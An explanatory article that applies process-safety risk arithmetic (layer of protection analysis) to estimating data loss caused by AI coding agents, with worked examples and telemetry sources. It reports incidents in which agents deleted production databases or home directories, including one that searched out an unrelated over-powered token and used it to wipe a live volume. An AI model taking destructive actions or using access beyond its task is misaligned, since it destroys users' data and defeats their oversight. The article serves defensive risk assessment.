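# Estimating the conditions under which an AI agent's destructive action causes harm

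## How an agent's destructive command becomes a loss

AI agents that write and run software sometimes delete or overwrite data their users wanted to keep. The damage depends largely on circumstances outside the agent: who is watching, which systems the agent can reach, and whether another copy of the data exists. Chemical engineers have a similar problem with leaks and overflows, most of which injure nobody. Since the 1990s they have used a simple method called layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate how often a leak becomes a disaster. The same arithmetic works for agents if someone can quantify the circumstances.

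A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, is a program that lets a language model work on a task using a computer's files and command line. When the user types a request, the model responds with a tool call, a structured instruction to do one thing, such as read a file, edit it or run a command. The program carries out the instruction and returns the result to the model, which then issues the next call. A session is one run of this loop, from the first request until the work stops, and can include anywhere from a few tool calls to several hundred.

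An approval prompt pauses the agent before a tool call that might do damage, until the user has seen the command and approved it. Users who find this tiresome, or who want the agent to work overnight, can often switch to a bypass mode, in which the agent acts with no prompt and no automatic review. Telling the agent in conversation to ask first is less reliable than an approval prompt. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes how the agent OpenClaw purged the emails of a safety director at Meta, who blamed the deletions on the agent losing her instruction to wait when it summarized its conversation history. A system can require approval for the exact command, but it cannot determine from the command alone which files will be deleted. In another case from the same paper, a helper agent running GPT-5.6 Sol got the location of the user's personal folder wrong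 while filling in a command, and erased the user's home directory.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let a person or program into a database or cloud service. An agent often runs with its user's permissions, so it may be able to use a key stored in a settings file on the user's laptop. Version control tools, most commonly Git, store snapshots of a project's files and let anyone return to an earlier one. They can't restore uncommitted work, meaning changes that nobody has yet saved as a snapshot. A backup is a separate copy of data, usually made on a schedule, that an operator can use to restore lost data.

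### From attempt to harm

An agent makes a destructive attempt when it issues a command that would delete, overwrite or damage something its user did not want touched. If the command runs on a real target, it causes a loss event, whether or not anyone can later undo the damage. Harm is the loss that remains after recovery, including downtime and repair work if the analyst counts them.

The sequence can stop early if the agent asks for permission. In 2025 an agent from the company Replit deleted a production database (the live one, which customers' data depends on) during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated the situation for two newer models, in Codex CLI and Claude Code, with approval prompts switched off. Both models still asked for permission, and the database remained intact.

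A destructive command can also cause a loss that backups only partly reverse. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and deleted it. Backups restored only part of the data. The whole deletion was the loss event, and the harm was the data that was never recovered, plus the cost of the repair. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, from Tom's Hardware, describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly wiped a finished television season. Harm was more likely in that case because nobody was supervising the agent and the server held the real material.

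The harm from file loss varies widely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 reported incidents and exploits in which agents affected users' files. Overwriting accounted for 44% of them and deletion for 39%. Where the reports made clear whether the user could recover, 40% of cases were unrecoverable: 23% ended in total loss, often because no backup existed, and 17% in partial loss, such as uncommitted work. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and the rest were easy to repair, sometimes with a single Git command. These shares probably overstate the harm from a typical loss, because a developer who quickly restores a file has little reason to report it.

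### The formula from process safety

A chemical plant usually has several defences against any one accident, such as a control system, an alarm with an operator to answer it, an automatic shut-off and a wall around the tank. People long argued about how many were enough, and sometimes the loudest or most persistent person in the room settled it, according to *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS). During the 1990s several companies developed their own numerical methods for deciding. Their engineers compared experience at a CCPS conference in Atlanta in October 1997 and agreed that the method needed a book. CCPS, a branch of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, assembled a team from a dozen firms, including Dow, DuPont and Shell, and published the book in 2001. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing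 LOPA*, think it likely that engineers have since carried out several million layer of protection analyses.

A companion guideline followed in 2013 or 2014 (sources give both years) and covers factors that are neither breakdowns nor safeguards. An enabling condition is a state that must hold for the initiating event to lead to a loss event. For example, a tank can overflow only while someone is filling it. A conditional modifier is the probability that a loss event, once it has happened, causes a given harm, such as the chance that escaped vapour ignites. AIChE's summary of the guideline separates the two by timing, with enabling conditions before the release of hazardous material and conditional modifiers generally after it. Classifying real cases requires additional rules.

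William Bridges and Arthur Dowell, two of the 2001 book's main authors, advised against publishing the guideline, but CCPS overruled them. *Conditional Modifiers and Enabling Events* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) explains that a plant can test a relief valve, but hardly anyone checks whether the assumed chance of ignition is right or notices when it changes. The same objection applies to agents, because a developer can paste a live database key into a settings file at any time and make the estimate out of date. Agents do have one advantage over refineries, which is that their software can log every session, so at least some of the conditions can be counted.

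With one initiating event, the formula is a single line of multiplication:

H = A × E × L₁ × L₂ × … × M

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| H | Frequency of the harm | Events per year |
| A | Frequency of the initiating event; for agents, of destructive attempts | Events per year |
| E | Probability that the enabling condition holds when the initiating event occurs | None (0 to 1) |
| L₁, L₂ … | Probability that each protection layer fails when the situation calls for it, which engineers term its probability of failure on demand (PFD) | None (0 to 1) |
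| M | Conditional modifier: probability that a loss event produces the harm in question | None (0 to 1) |

The product without M is the frequency of loss events. An organisation that cares about every deletion of live data, recovered or not, can use that figure. Each condition or modifier that matters gets its own factor. If several kinds of mistake can lead to the same harm, the analyst calculates the product for each and adds the results. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), by the UK's Process Safety Leadership Group, sets out this general form. Only A and H have a unit, so counting attempts per thousand sessions gives harms per thousand sessions.

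The probabilities can be multiplied only if each one is conditional on the earlier factors. M should therefore be the chance that data is unrecoverable after an agent has deleted it, which may differ from the chance that a randomly chosen database lacks a backup. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes the same stepwise product of conditional probabilities for AI risks in general. LOPA has a stricter rule for protection layers, which must work independently of one another and of the initiating event. When they do not, Bridges and colleagues direct analysts to fault trees or event trees, which map out the combinations of failures.

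### A fuel tank and a database

Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, works through an example modelled on the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005, when petrol overflowed from a tank and the vapour caught fire. In the example, ships deliver petrol to a storage site 50 times a year. About once in 200 deliveries, someone opens the valves to the wrong tank, which may already be full. This initiating event therefore occurs 0.005 × 50 = 0.25 times a year. E is 1 because the calculation already includes only deliveries, which are the times when a tank can overflow.

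The site has a high-level alarm with an operator to respond, a second operator who checks the level independently, and an automatic trip. Chambers gives each a failure probability of 0.1. The loss event, a petrol spill, then happens 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00025 times a year, or once in 4,000 years. For a spill to become an explosion that endangers people, the air must be calm enough for the vapour to gather (probability 0.03), the cloud must ignite (0.8), and someone must be in the area (1, since the cloud can reach beyond the fence). Multiplying by these modifiers cuts the frequency by a factor of about forty, to 0.000006 a year, or about once in 170,000 years.

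The independence rule applies to another cause in the same example, a stuck level gauge on the tank. The high-level alarm takes its reading from that gauge, so it fails too, and Chambers gives it a failure probability of 1 for this cause. An approval prompt has much the same weakness when the user relies on the agent's own account of what the command will do. If the agent has mistaken the live database for a test copy, its explanation contains the same mistake.

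Chambers warns against reusing the example's values elsewhere, and Bridges and colleagues say any LOPA result could be too high or too low by a factor of ten or more. They regard calculated risks below one in 10,000 a year as meaningless because ordinary human error that affects several safeguards at once is likely to add far more risk than that. An agent analysis will usually involve much higher frequencies, perhaps several attempts a month, so an organisation can compare its estimate with what actually happens.

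This example uses hypothetical figures for an agent that deletes a database. A company's developers run 20,000 sessions a year, and in one session out of 2,000 the agent issues a command that would delete a database someone wanted, so A is 10 a year. In a tenth of those cases the agent holds a working credential for the live database, so E is 0.1. Review fails to stop the command half the time, so L is 0.5. Loss events then occur at 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 a year, or one every two years. If the company cannot restore the data in a fifth of them, M is 0.2 and H is 0.1, or one permanent loss every ten years.

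The attempt rate is only one factor in that product, and the others can change the result from zero to ten losses a year. For example, an agent might work in a container, an isolated environment on a computer that a user can delete and recreate in seconds. If the container holds only sample data and can't reach any other system, a command that would ruin a business elsewhere causes only a short delay.

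| Where the same agent works | A (per year) | E | L | M | H (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable container with no live credentials | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| The company above | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Live server, bypass mode, no usable backup | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Ranking models by how often they attempt something destructive would give all three rows the same rank. It would also mislead a buyer who compared a careful model on the live server with a careless one in the container. Halving A halves H, but removing a credential can reduce E from 1 to nearly 0 without changing the model.

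Holding A at 10 in every row is a simplification, because the attempt rate varies with the situation the agent meets. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* tested Codex CLI and Claude Code on ten past incidents. Both products repeated one of them, a deletion involving placeholder files, in every session that reproduced the hazard. Neither product caused harm in any of its 27 sessions on the other nine incidents. The models missed hazards that would also have passed the user's own check, such as a placeholder with the right checksum, a short code used to confirm that a copy matches its original. An average over all ten incidents would mostly reflect which incidents the testers had picked. Even if the 27 sessions were a random sample, zero harmful ones would still be compatible with a true rate of about one in ten.

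Tests of this kind can help estimate A, but only for the situations they cover. They cannot provide E, L or M for a particular company, because those depend on its developers' settings, keys and backups. Public incident reports usually begin with a loss, so they leave out attempts that a prompt stopped or that hit a container that held nothing important.

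## Deciding what kind of factor each condition is

It matters whether an analyst files a fact such as "the agent was in bypass mode" under E, L or M, even though multiplying the three gives the same answer in any order. Some factors belong only in some calculations, and an analyst who files one fact in two places will count it twice.

### Choosing the endpoint

The analyst first has to choose the endpoint, which is the event to count. For agents, this will usually be either the deletion of live data or its permanent loss. *Use and Misuse of Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers*, a paper Chastain presented for the Eastman Chemical Company, gives the equivalent rule for plants. A company estimating how often people get hurt includes the chances of ignition, of someone being nearby and of injury. If its safety limits concern only the release of material, it leaves out all three. Similarly,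 an analyst counting deletions leaves out the chance that a backup fails.

A mismatch between the endpoint and the limit can hide substantial risk. Suppose a company tolerates one deletion of live data every two years because its backups usually work. The limit already takes credit for the backups. If the company then multiplies its estimated deletion rate by an M of 0.2, it could have five deletions in two years and still appear to meet the limit. AIChE's *When AND When NOT to Use Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers* warns against the same mistake in plants whose severity categories already allow for ignition or injury.

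### Sorting the conditions

Once the endpoint is clear, the analyst can ask four questions about each condition:

1. Did someone put it there to stop the command? Then it is a protection layer, and L is the probability that it fails.
2. Is it a safeguard of that sort that is missing, switched off or broken? Then L is 1 for the attempts it would have covered, and the analyst adds no further factor.
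3. Is it a state that must hold before the command can do damage, and neither a safeguard nor a fault? Then it is an enabling condition, E.
4. Does it matter only after the data has gone? Then it belongs in M if the endpoint is harm, and nowhere if the endpoint is the deletion.

| Condition | If the endpoint is a deletion | If the endpoint is a permanent loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass mode | Absent protection layer (L = 1) | Absent protection layer (L = 1) |
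| Working production credential within reach | Enabling condition (E) | Enabling condition (E) |
| Files outside version control, or uncommitted work | Leave out | Conditional modifier (M) |
| Backup missing or unusable | Leave out | Failed mitigation, included in M |

Analysts could reasonably disagree about every row. An approval prompt exists to stop dangerous commands, so a user who switches it off removes a protection layer. Under the current CCPS definition, given in AIChE's summary of the guideline, an enabling condition is "neither a failure nor a protection layer", so bypass mode does not qualify. Older practice was looser, and Baybutt (2013), in *Addressing Enablers in Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, illustrates CCPS's 2001 definition with a bypassed high-level alarm that lets a tank overflow. *Addressing Enablers in LOPA*, from Baybutt's consultancy Primatech, treats a disabled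 alarm in the same way and would let an analyst divide the frequency by ten if the alarm is disabled a tenth of the time.

Someone with that training would use the share of attempts made in bypass mode as E. This can work, but attempts made with the prompt on then need a separate calculation, because users approve some bad commands.

A working key in a settings file can be classed as an enabling condition, because it is a state of the computer and the command fails without it. But a company might deliberately keep production keys off developers' laptops and scan for stray keys every night. This practice is a safeguard, and the analyst can treat it as one if the company tests it. Bridges and colleagues list seven attributes that a protection layer needs before anyone relies on it, including independence from the other layers, regular audits and a formal review of every change. A laptop that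 happens to have no production key has none of these attributes. The analyst credits the absence of the key only once, whichever label they choose.

In some cases the credential is always present, such as when an agent works directly on the live server. Baybutt calls such fixed features "givens". A boiler house next to a fuel tank is a given source of ignition, whereas welding nearby is an occasional one. For the agent on the live server, E is 1, so the analyst can drop it from the formula.

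Version control and backups both matter only after a deletion, but they are different kinds of factor. Uncommitted work is a circumstance, like the wind direction when gas escapes. A backup is a system that people pay for, run and can test, so "failed mitigation" is a better description of a bad one, and M should include its measured failure rate. Files that nobody put into Git could be either a circumstance or a failed mitigation, depending on whether the team relies on Git for recovery. CCPS's own material has the same overlap. AIChE counts ignition as a conditional modifier, but notes that the controls on ignition sources can appear as barriers in a diagram of the accident.

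The wording of the endpoint can change how much a backup should lower the estimated risk of harm. For example, a backup that takes two days to restore prevents the harm if the endpoint is permanent loss, but not if it is an outage of more than a day.

### Counting the same human twice

Human attention is the easiest factor to count twice, because it looks like both a condition ("nobody was watching") and a safeguard ("a developer reviews the commands"). The company in the earlier example has ten destructive attempts a year and a working production credential in a tenth of them, so it has one dangerous attempt a year. Suppose someone is watching during 60% of dangerous attempts and stops five out of six of those. All of the unwatched 40% get through, as does a sixth of the watched 60%, which gives 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, the value of L in that example.

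| How the analyst counts the human | Calculation | Loss events per year |
|---|---|---|
| Once, as a protection layer that is sometimes absent | 1 × (0.4 + 0.6 × ⅙) | 0.5 |
| As a condition, and again through the average failure rate of review | 1 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.2 |
| As a condition, and again through the watcher's own miss rate | 1 × 0.4 × ⅙ | 0.07 |

Both numbers in the second row are correct, but the average failure rate of 0.5 already includes the cases in which nobody was there. The third row multiplies the chance that nobody is watching by the chance that the person watching misses the command, but these can't both happen. The resulting estimate is one loss every fifteen years instead of one every two.

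An analyst who wants to keep "nobody watching" as an enabling condition can split the problem into two scenarios and add the results. The unwatched scenario occurs 0.4 times a year and has no review layer. The watched scenario occurs 0.6 times a year and has a review layer that fails one time in six, so the total is 0.5 a year. Leaving out the watched scenario gives 0.4, which is a smaller error than counting the human twice.

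### Part-time hazards and hidden faults

Some hazards exist only part of the time. For these, CCPS allows an analyst to use the fraction of time at risk as an enabling condition if the failure that starts the accident is immediately obvious. If a pump stops during continuous production, for example, the operators soon see the flow drop. But a valve that has jammed open may go unnoticed for weeks, until the dangerous phase begins and the valve has to close. AIChE calls such faults unrevealed, or latent, and allows analysts to use the fraction for them only if the plant reliably finds and fixes them before the dangerous phase begins, or if its design makes them obvious.

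Bridges and colleagues illustrate the mistake with a chemical reaction that takes eight hours and can run out of control if cooling fails during two of them. An analyst might divide the critical hours by the hours in a year, which for 500 batches gives 1,000 ÷ 8,760, or about 0.11. But the cooling pump can trip at any time, and if nobody checks it, the next batch will enter its critical two hours without cooling and run out of control. The factor for such faults should be 1, so the analyst's estimate is about nine times too low. The plant can justify the lower factor by fitting alarms to the cooling water and forbidding operators to start the critical step until they have checked the water.

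Software has the same problem. Suppose a company gives agents a production credential only during a two-hour release window each Friday, which is about 1.2% of the week. If an agent tries to delete the live database on a Tuesday, the server refuses and logs the error, so 1.2% is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that such an attempt happens while the agent has the credential. But if the agent writes a clean-up script on Tuesday with the wrong database name in it, the script can sit in the release folder until Friday and then run with the credential it needs. The company can't use the 1.2% estimate for this kind of mistake unless someone tests new scripts before each release.

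A backup job that stopped months ago is another latent failure, hidden until a restore test or a real deletion exposes it. CCPS accepts that it is sometimes necessary to analyse two failures together, though engineers sometimes refuse to, dismissing the combination as "double jeopardy". A stopped backup job is a good candidate for this analysis because it can go undetected for a long time before an agent makes the second mistake.

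Plants that switch between products have periods, which CCPS calls campaigns, when different raw materials or equipment settings create different risks. A software company's equivalent might be a database migration. Suppose agents hold production credentials only during eight weeks of migrations a year, and six of their ten attempts a year fall in those weeks because agents issue more deletion commands when their job is to move databases. Six attempts a year are then dangerous. Multiplying the ten attempts by the fraction of the year spent on migrations (8/52, or 0.15) would give only 1.5. AIChE requires the condition to be independent of the rest of the sequence, and this one isn't, because attempts are more frequent during migrations. Giving the migration weeks their own attempt rate corrects the estimate and also shows how high the risk rises during those weeks, which CCPS calls peak risk.

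### Why engineers distrust these factors

Chastain calls enabling conditions and conditional modifiers "some of the most contentious factors" in the method and warns that misusing them can lead to grossly wrong estimates.

Bridges and colleagues reviewed about 200 scenarios with the staff of one large client and found that the client had misapplied the probability of someone being present roughly 90% of the time. It got the probability of a vessel bursting wrong about as often, and time at risk wrong in essentially every case. The reviewers applied their own rules, which are stricter than CCPS's, so another team might have found fewer errors. This is only one client, but the motive the reviewers describe could easily recur elsewhere. The company had set a limit of one death in 100,000 years for each scenario, and these factors were the only way to get the calculation under it.

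Primatech also warns that an analyst whose result is ten times too high may be tempted to cut an existing factor by ten or add another one, which fixes the problem only on paper. It calls for process data or expert opinion to support every value. Baybutt also suggests using no more than three such factors in a scenario and limiting their combined reduction to a hundredfold. He would generally use a factor only if it is 0.1 or lower, and would round anything from 0.5 upwards to 1.

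There is also a good case for using conditional modifiers. *Don't be Afraid of Conditional Modifiers* (2016), an industry conference paper, argues that careful use gives a clearer and more accurate picture of risk, and notes that engineers used these factors in detailed risk analysis long before LOPA existed. AIChE notes that a company that assumes every leak ignites may spend its safety budget in the wrong place. Under that assumption, a leak beside a furnace also looks the same as one in an empty field. Even Bridges and colleagues concede that omitting the modifiers can overstate the risk when a company's endpoint is injury, though they prefer to build the circumstances into the severity categories.

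The case for including the factors is stronger for agents than for refineries. If an analyst sets E to 1 everywhere, a disposable container with no live credentials appears to have five loss events a year, the same as a company laptop with a production key on it. That estimate is wrong, and it would direct effort towards the container.

Baybutt's limits need some adjustment for agents, because companies can measure some of these factors. In the earlier example M was 0.2, which does not meet his threshold of 0.1. A cautious analyst would set M to 1, raising the estimate from one permanent loss every ten years to one every two years. That makes sense if 0.2 was a guess, but if the company has tried 200 realistic restores and 40 failed, it has little reason to discard the figure. The ban on inventing a factor to meet a target applies to agents unchanged.

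### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Crane, the company's founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Abdelwahab presents Railway's account, as the cloud provider that hosted the data, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

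Reports give different dates for the deletion. Crane places it on a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of April 23, which makes it April 24. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* gives the same date, but The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* gives April 25. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an incident monitor entry dated April 27, reports significant data loss but omits the recovery, so an analyst relying on it would record a permanent loss.

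The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential that didn't match. By Crane's account, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a storage disk. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the holder to delete volumes. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give the service instructions, and the live database was gone in nine seconds.

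The initiating event is the request to delete the volume, and the enabling condition is the token. An analyst could easily have missed the token and got E wrong, either by sorting sessions by task and setting E to 0 for "staging", or by checking only the credentials PocketOS had given the agent for the job. E depended on whether a search of the machine would turn up a token. Bridges and colleagues have a comparable rule for industrial plants. If an alarm sends operators to the danger area, the probability that someone is present is 1, however rarely they normally go there. The same reasoning applies to an agent that searches for keys when it gets stuck.

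An analyst could also call the token a failed safeguard, since it gave far more access than the domain work required. Crane says every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but admits that Railway's set-up process did not make the option obvious. Either way, the agent could delete the volume, and the analyst should count the excess access only once.

Very few safeguards stood between the request and the loss. The agent had written rules against taking destructive steps unless the user asked, but the model that made the mistake also had to apply the rules, so they don't qualify as an independent layer. Railway's API required no confirmation and deleted volumes immediately, while its dashboard, the web page where customers manage their systems, held deleted volumes for 48 hours. Deletions through the dashboard and through the API were therefore two scenarios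 with different protection, and an average of the two would have been inaccurate for both.

PocketOS's volume backups disappeared along with the volume. Crane says Railway stored them on the same volume. Abdelwahab says the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable. Either way, PocketOS couldn't use them that weekend, because the request that destroyed its data also took away its means of restoring it. Given this kind of deletion, the probability that the backups would fail was 1. The company fell back on a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

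Railway then recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes an April 27 message in which Crane reported the recovery. Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, though Abdelwahab does not say whether the recovery used them. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage and a recovery that took two days. The incident therefore counts as one event whether the endpoint is a deletion or an outage of more than a day, but as zero events if the endpoint is permanent loss of the database.

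Nobody could have relied on that rescue beforehand, so an analyst who set M to 0 because the host "has backups" would have been guessing. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still had not told Crane whether the rescue was possible. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's support forum, describes an earlier case in which another customer deleted the wrong volume with the same API command, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

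On May 1, Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that volumes deleted through the API would also remain recoverable for 48 hours. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays deletion of the backups as well. The delay is a mitigation and belongs in M if the loss event is the moment the command takes effect on live data. Some analysts would instead call it a protection layer, because they consider nothing lost until the 48 hours run out. The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but if an unattended agent deletes a volume on Friday evening, its owner has only until Sunday evening to recover it.

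The delay also has gaps. In May a customer accidentally replaced a database volume, and the reply in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) offered the 48-hour period for deleted volumes but not for wiped ones. In July another customer reattached a deleted volume but could not open the files, according to *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026).

The change reduces M but does not change E, because an agent can still find a powerful token on a developer's machine. In a later forum thread, *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a customer asked for a token that would let an agent read production data without changing it. The customer was told that Railway had no such token and was advised to instruct the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, which is similar to the instruction PocketOS's agent had been given.

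## Choosing what the fraction is a fraction of

In the formula, E and L are probabilities given a destructive attempt. Published figures are nearly always shares of something else, such as users, sessions or tool calls, because those are easier to count. "Agents run in bypass mode 25% of the time" could mean 25% of developers, sessions or working hours, and these shares can differ greatly within one company.

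The average number of people in an area can be a poor guide to how many are there during an incident, for example when an alarm sends operators into the danger area. Bridges and colleagues describe an incident at a shift change, when two shifts of operators, mechanics, foremen and engineers were present, trying to work out what was going wrong.

### One condition, five fractions

A hypothetical company has 200 developers and 20,000 sessions a year. An ordinary session has 20 tool calls and stays open for two hours, mostly waiting for the developer. A session in bypass mode has 100 tool calls and stays open for one hour.

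| Unit | Total | In bypass mode | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers who used the mode at least once | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Sessions | 20,000 | 5,000 | 25% |
| Hours with a session open | 35,000 | 5,000 | 14% |
| Tool calls | 800,000 | 500,000 | 62.5% |
| Destructive attempts | 10 | 7 | 70% |

The analyst needs the fraction in the last row. The other fractions are also correct, and a report could present any of them as the share of agent use that is in bypass mode.

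Real sessions are at least this uneven. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers. The median session had 25 tool calls, the mean was 101, and the top 1% had more than about 1,400. A few very long sessions therefore account for much of what the agents did, but a per-session figure gives them hardly any weight.

Hours are a worse denominator. The same sessions stayed open for a mean of 8.2 hours but a median of about five minutes, because some developers left them open for days. The agents spent 92% of the total time waiting for the human. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found the same pattern in a day's traffic from a commercial coding agent, whose 35,037 sessions were idle for far longer than they were working. An agent issues no commands while it waits for its user, so agent-hours should include only the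 time it spends working.

### Converting sessions into attempts

If the analyst knows the share of sessions in which a condition holds (p), and how many times more tool calls those sessions make than the others (r), the share of tool calls made under the condition is:

q = pr ÷ (pr + 1 − p)

With p = 0.25 and r = 5, this is 1.25 ÷ (1.25 + 0.75) = 0.625, so a quarter of the sessions account for 62.5% of the tool calls.

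Using 62.5% as the share of attempts also assumes that a tool call is equally likely to be a destructive attempt in bypass sessions and in other sessions. This may be false, partly because many calls can't delete anything. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) gathered 635,886 sessions from GitHub's cloud agent platform. About 40% of the tool calls were file operations, which include viewing and searching as well as editing, and 37% were shell commands. If shell commands made up half of the calls in bypass sessions but a quarter elsewhere, and attempts were proportional to shell commands, r would effectively be 10, and 77% of attempts would happen in bypass mode.

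The error could also go the other way if developers save bypass mode for disposable containers and routine jobs, where little of value could be lost. If a call in those sessions is a fifth as likely to be a destructive attempt, the share falls back to 25%. Long sessions complicate the estimate further, because an agent that has summarized its history may have lost an instruction it was following, as OpenClaw reportedly did. Destructive attempts would then rise faster than the number of calls.

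Counting attempts directly would avoid these problems, but there are too few of them. Seven attempts out of ten is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 35% to 93%. To estimate the share to within ten percentage points either way, the company would need about 90 attempts, which would take nine years at ten a year.

A reasonable compromise is to count the commands that could delete or overwrite something, such as a file or a database table. There will be thousands of these, nearly all of them wanted, and a person can check a sample to see whether the unwanted ones are concentrated in one permission mode. Claude Code and Codex already keep most of the necessary information. Zhu and colleagues found that both save a log of each session by default, with the permission mode, the time of every event and the full text of each tool call.

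The count of attempts has to include commands that someone stopped. Suppose 62.5% of attempts happen in bypass mode, and reviewers catch five out of six of the rest. In a log of executed commands only, bypass mode would account for 91% of the entries. The analyst might then use 0.91 as the share of attempts with no review, which is too high because review has already removed most of the other attempts from the log. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents, sets a suitable standard: every attempted tool call should leave a record of the permission decision, and a denied or cancelled call should have its own outcome, so nobody mistakes it for one that ran. An agent that is refused may try a different command for the same purpose, and the analyst should count those tries as one attempt.

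### Anthropic's million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by thousands of customers' agents through its public API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models. Anthropic had Claude classify the calls and estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval requirement. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

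These are shares of tool calls, so an agent that makes many calls per task carries more weight. Suppose a coding agent makes 200 calls per task with a developer watching, and a customer service agent makes four with nobody watching. If they complete the same number of tasks, a random sample of calls would show a human involved in about 98% of calls, though half the tasks had no human involved at all. Anthropic acknowledges this bias and gives repeated file edits in software work as an example. The bias matters less for estimating harm from destructive commands, because an agent that makes more calls has more chances to issue one. Shares from a sample of customers or tasks would first need to be converted to shares of calls.

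The labels are a bigger problem, because Claude judged each call from the instructions and conversation around it and could not inspect the customer's systems. When Anthropic checked by hand, Claude's "no human involved" labels were nearly always right, but it sometimes reported a human where there was none, so Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. However, a customer may have reviewers later in the process who don't appear in the API traffic. Anthropic also could not separate real work from security tests, or link calls into sessions.

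None of the three percentages can be used directly in the formula. The 80% combines restricted permissions, which may affect E, with human approval, which affects L. The 73% is an average across tasks, and human involvement ranged from 87% on the simplest to 67% on the most complex. If destructive attempts happen mainly during complex work, the 67% is closer to what an analyst needs. The 0.8% is neither an attempt rate nor a value for M, because most irreversible actions are presumably ones the user wanted, and whether a deletion is irreversible depends on backups that Claude could not inspect.

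The share of calls that are both irreversible and unsupervised can't be found by multiplying the 0.8% by the 27% of calls with no apparent human. The result, about one call in 500, would be valid only if irreversible actions were as likely as any others to have a human involved, which the separate percentages can't establish.

### What each source can observe

| Source | Usual unit | What it can reveal | Main bias |
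|---|---|---|---|
| Product telemetry | Tool calls or sessions | Commands and settings across many customers | Covers one provider; usually omits customers' keys, backups and reviewers |
| Configuration scan | Files or machines | Permissions and stored keys | Covers only the files a scanner can reach; no record of use |
| Survey | People | Habits and reasons that leave no log | Depends on memory, wording and who answers |
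| Incident report | Losses | How several conditions combined in a real case | Omits attempts that did no damage |
| Audit of one's own agents | Any, including attempts | Commands, settings, keys and backups together | Small numbers, and machines without logging |

What telemetry misses depends on where it is recorded. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Messy Middle*, monitored four coding agents in a small deployment for 93 days. They compared the agents' own session logs with the records of a gateway, a proxy through which requests to a model can pass. The gateway missed 98.7% of the agents' requests, recording only 91 of 6,775, because the rest used subscription logins that did not go through it. In a separate trace of 60 requests, the gateway had sent them all to MiniMax-M2.7, but Claude Code's log named Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anyone using Claude Code's log to compare attempt rates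 between models would have attributed these requests to the wrong model.

Providers also have trouble telling sessions apart. *SMetric* (2026) analyses traffic from another commercial coding agent, whose requests carried no session identifier, so the researchers had to reconstruct the sessions afterwards.

Configuration scans can cover thousands of developers with little effort, but the fraction they produce is a fraction of files. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub repositories. Of these, 22.2% let the agent run any file removal command without asking, and only 1.1% contained any rule denying an action. Developers normally keep these files out of shared repositories, so the ones who published them may be less careful than average. The files also don't show how often their owners run the agent.

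The choice of denominator can change a reported fraction by a factor of more than a hundred. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* reports a scan of about 46,500 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Of these, 428 contained a Claude Code settings file, and 33 of those files, in 30 packages, contained credentials. Credentials appeared in about one in 13 settings files, or one in 1,550 packages scanned. Neither fraction is the chance that an agent making a destructive attempt has a usable credential, since developers keep keys in many other places and some of the published keys may no longer work.

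Scanning repositories for signs of agent use undercounts it because, according to *Agentic Much?* (2026), developers can switch off the traces that agents leave in commits. Hou and colleagues add that any dataset built from commits omits sessions that ended without a commit.

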